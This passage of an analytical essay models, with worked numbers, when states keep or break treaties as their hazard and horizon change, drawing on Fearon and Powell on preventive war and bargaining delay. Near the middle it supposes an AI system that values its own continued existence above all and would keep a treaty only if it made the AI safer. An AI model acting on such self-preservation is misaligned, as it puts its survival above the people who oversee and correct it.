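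| 40–60 | 17% | 28% |
| 60–80 | 9% | 26% |
| All later years | 9% | 24% |

More than half of such states fall in the first 20 years, and these make up about two thirds of the states that ever fall.

Some danger presumably always remains. Otherwise, a 24% chance of lasting forever would make the future infinitely valuable to a state with no time preference, and no temptation could outweigh restraint. Suppose that a danger of 0.2% a year never goes away, that this figure includes every danger to the state's rival, and that the two face the hard case. At the start, when the state is in most danger, the weights on later rounds add up to 12.8. Restraint requires 19, so the state breaches. If it survives, the sum reaches 18.9 after ten years and 25 after twenty, so restraint becomes possible soon after the tenth year.

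Even then, the prospect of security makes the state much more patient from the first day. If the hazard stayed at its initial 5.2% forever, the weights would add up to only 1.5. Because the state expects the hazard to fall, it would keep the bargain immediately if the temptation were 25, which requires a sum of 11.

The states could also sign a treaty that takes effect in twenty years. Both would expect to keep it, because by then each would be patient enough to do so. Until then, the treaty would not limit either state. That might be tolerable for a cap on missiles, which they could dismantle later, but not for a ban on inventing something, since they could not undo the invention.

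Too much security can also undermine the treaty, because strong defences make punishment less severe. If they raise the payoff from mutual breach to 2, the weights must add up to 38, which takes almost fifty years in this example.

There are historical reasons to doubt that entrenchment usually reinforces itself in this way. MacAskill mentions the purges of the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot as an attempt to hold on to power, but Pol Pot's government fell to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979, less than four years after it took power. MacAskill's better example is the American Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries, though in modified form. The leaders he imagines also run a world government, so they have no foreign enemy.

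A lower average hazard among older states doesn't necessarily mean that states become safer with age. If half of all new states have a constant hazard of 1% a year and the other half 9%, the average hazard among the survivors falls from 5% to 2.3% in twenty years because more of the fragile states have ended, although no state has become safer. A record of falling risk, such as *Cliophysics* found for the early years of some African regimes, could come from this sorting or from real gains in security. A state that doesn't know which type it is should expect the same falling risk in both cases, but the cause matters to a government deciding whether effort will make it safer.

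### When conduct changes the hazard

Restraint may lower the hazard, since arms races can lead to wars and accidents. Suppose two states in the hard case face a total hazard of 0.7% a year if both keep restraint and 4% if both breach. For simplicity, assume that whatever ends one state also ends the other, and that a state gets nothing after it ends.

| | Both keep restraint | Both breach |
|---|---|---|
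| Total hazard per year | 0.7% | 4% |
| Average time before an ending | 143 years | 25 years |
| Discount factor over ten years | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Value to a state of carrying on | 44.4 | 3.0 |
| Value of changing course alone | 43.0 | 2.0 |

In both columns, neither state gains by changing course alone. States that trust each other are fairly safe, which makes them patient enough to stay trustworthy. Without trust, they race, which shortens their lives and leaves them little reason to stop. The states in the two columns have identical goals and no time preference, but someone who measured their discount factors would find one pair patient and the other impatient, and might wrongly blame the race on impatience that the race had caused.

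The danger of a race makes restraint easier to sustain than the basic formula implies. If the hazard stayed at 0.7% a year whatever the states did, the discount factor of 0.93 would be below the threshold of 0.95, a breach would be worth 54.8, and restraint would fail. But a breach raises the hazard to 4%, so restraint survives at any peacetime hazard up to 0.72% a year, compared with 0.51% when the states' conduct doesn't affect the hazard.

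Restraint can also leave a state exposed. Suppose a treaty limits the weapons of two states while a third power stays outside it. The hazard is 1.5% a year if the two states disarm and 0.5% if they arm. The temptation is mild, at 5, with a ten-year lag. If the hazard were 1.5% in either case, restraint would be worth 21.5 and a breach 11.2, so the treaty would hold easily. But because arming makes the states safer, a breach is worth 24.5, more than the 21.5 from restraint, and the treaty fails.

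Patience makes this worse. If both states serve electorates that discount the future by 3% a year, restraint is worth 8.3 and breach 7.4, so they keep the treaty. States with no time preference break the same treaty because they care about the distant years, when the extra danger would affect them, as much as about this one.

How much a state values survival also matters once its conduct affects the hazard. When conduct had no effect, adding a fixed amount to the payoff in every round the state survived would not have changed its choice. Suppose each round of existence is worth an extra 10. In the arms-race example, restraint is then worth 192 and breach 73, so the state has a much stronger reason to keep the treaty. In the example with the third power, restraint is worth 93 and breach 230, so it has a much stronger reason to break it. An AI system that wanted above all to continue existing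 would be a reliable treaty partner only if the treaty made it safer.

### Reasons to strike first

The most drastic way to lower a hazard is to destroy whoever poses it. But war is destructive and risky, so rational states should normally find a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions.

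Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and each faces a hazard of 5% a year. The territory is worth 20.5, counting this year's yield in full. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 2. Fighting is therefore worth 8.3 to each, or 16.5 in total. The war would waste 4, so any split that gives each side at least 8.3 is better for both.

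Such a deal can still fail if one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large and rapid shifts in power. Suppose state A has a 70% chance of winning today, but B's new weapons will cut that to 30% in a year. Fighting now is worth 12.4 to A. If A waits, B can soon offer it as little as it would get by fighting from weakness, which is worth only 3.9 today. To keep the peace, B would have to give A another 8.4 this year, but the territory yields only 1. B can promise to hand over the rest later, but Powell argues that B will want to break the promise once it is strong. A foresees this and attacks. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* observes that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war but know the guarantee would be worthless.

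A short horizon would prevent war here. If A's hazard were above about 27% a year, A would not expect to benefit from the territory for long enough to make fighting worthwhile. A more secure and patient A would have more to lose from its decline.

The speed of the shift matters more than its final size. If A's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year, from 70% to 30% over forty years, B can keep the peace by letting A have about 80% of this year's yield and gradually less afterwards. Inspections or joint research that slowed a rival's progress could therefore prevent a war even if they did not change who ended up stronger. The AI-enforced treaties that MacAskill describes would make B's promise binding once the enforcing systems were in place.

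Advanced AI could produce the sudden shifts that Powell's argument concerns. MacAskill expects that if AI progress accelerates itself, even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's analysis and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk in the period before one state develops superintelligence. A state close to lock-in escape velocity would pose the same problem for its neighbours, because they would soon lose their last chance to stop it. The state's early fragility and its neighbours' fear of its later strength would then undermine restraint at the same time.

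A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, even when neither side is rising. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary, Powell reasons that a state that does not strike lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose each state would have a 70% chance of winning if it struck first. Each can get about 12.4 by striking, so together they would need at least 24.7 to be content with peace, but the territory is worth only 20.5. However they divide it, at least one state would do better by striking, even if it were certain that the other would never attack.

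Peace would require the war to inflict a one-off loss of at least 4.1 on each side. At a hazard of 1% a year, the loss would have to be about 20, because a one-off loss matters less when the winner expects to enjoy the prize for longer. Lasting damage deters patient states much better. If war permanently ruined 30% of the territory, a first strike would win on average only 49% of the territory's original value. That is less than the half each state could have in peace, so a first strike would not be worthwhile however long a state's horizon.

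Powell also describes a separate motive for attacking, which is that guarding against a threat can cost more than trying to remove it. If deterring a rival costs 0.2 a year and a war to eliminate it has an expected cost of 10, a state facing a hazard of 5% tolerates the rival because deterrence costs 4.1 in total, but at 1% deterrence costs 20 and the state attacks. A government that expected to rule for centuries would add up centuries of military budgets, which few human governments do.

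### Why a long horizon can delay agreement

A long horizon can keep two states from agreeing on terms even when neither wants to fight. Fearon (1998) argues this for states that bargain over a treaty before they have to enforce it.

Two states could sign either of two versions of a treaty. Under each version, the favoured state gets 4 a year and the other state gets 2. Without a treaty, both get 1 a year. Each state holds out, hoping the other will give way. Let H be the total yearly hazard. If a state gives way now, it gets 2 a year for as long as the bargain lasts, which is worth 2/H. If it holds out, it loses 1 a year while it waits, but it gains an extra 2/H if the other state gives way first.

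In the symmetric equilibrium, each state concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If that rate is c, the gain from waiting is c × 2/H a year and the loss is 1 a year, so c = H/2. Since either state may concede first, the first concession comes at a rate of H. If nothing ends the bargaining before then, the average wait is 1/H, which is 20 years at a hazard of 5% and 200 years at 0.5%.

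The states therefore waste all the extra time that their security gives them. Whatever the hazard, the chance that one of them collapses before they agree is one half. On average, each gets no more than it would have by accepting the worse terms on the first day.

The same game has equilibria without this delay, in which one particular state gives way at once because both expect it to, perhaps because of custom or an earlier treaty. The states can also leave less to fight over by taking turns with the better terms. If they switch every ten years, the only dispute left is who goes first. At a hazard of 0.5%, the average wait then falls from 200 years to about two and a half, and it is almost the same at a hazard of 5%. This arrangement has no expiry date, so there is no final round in which both sides would breach.
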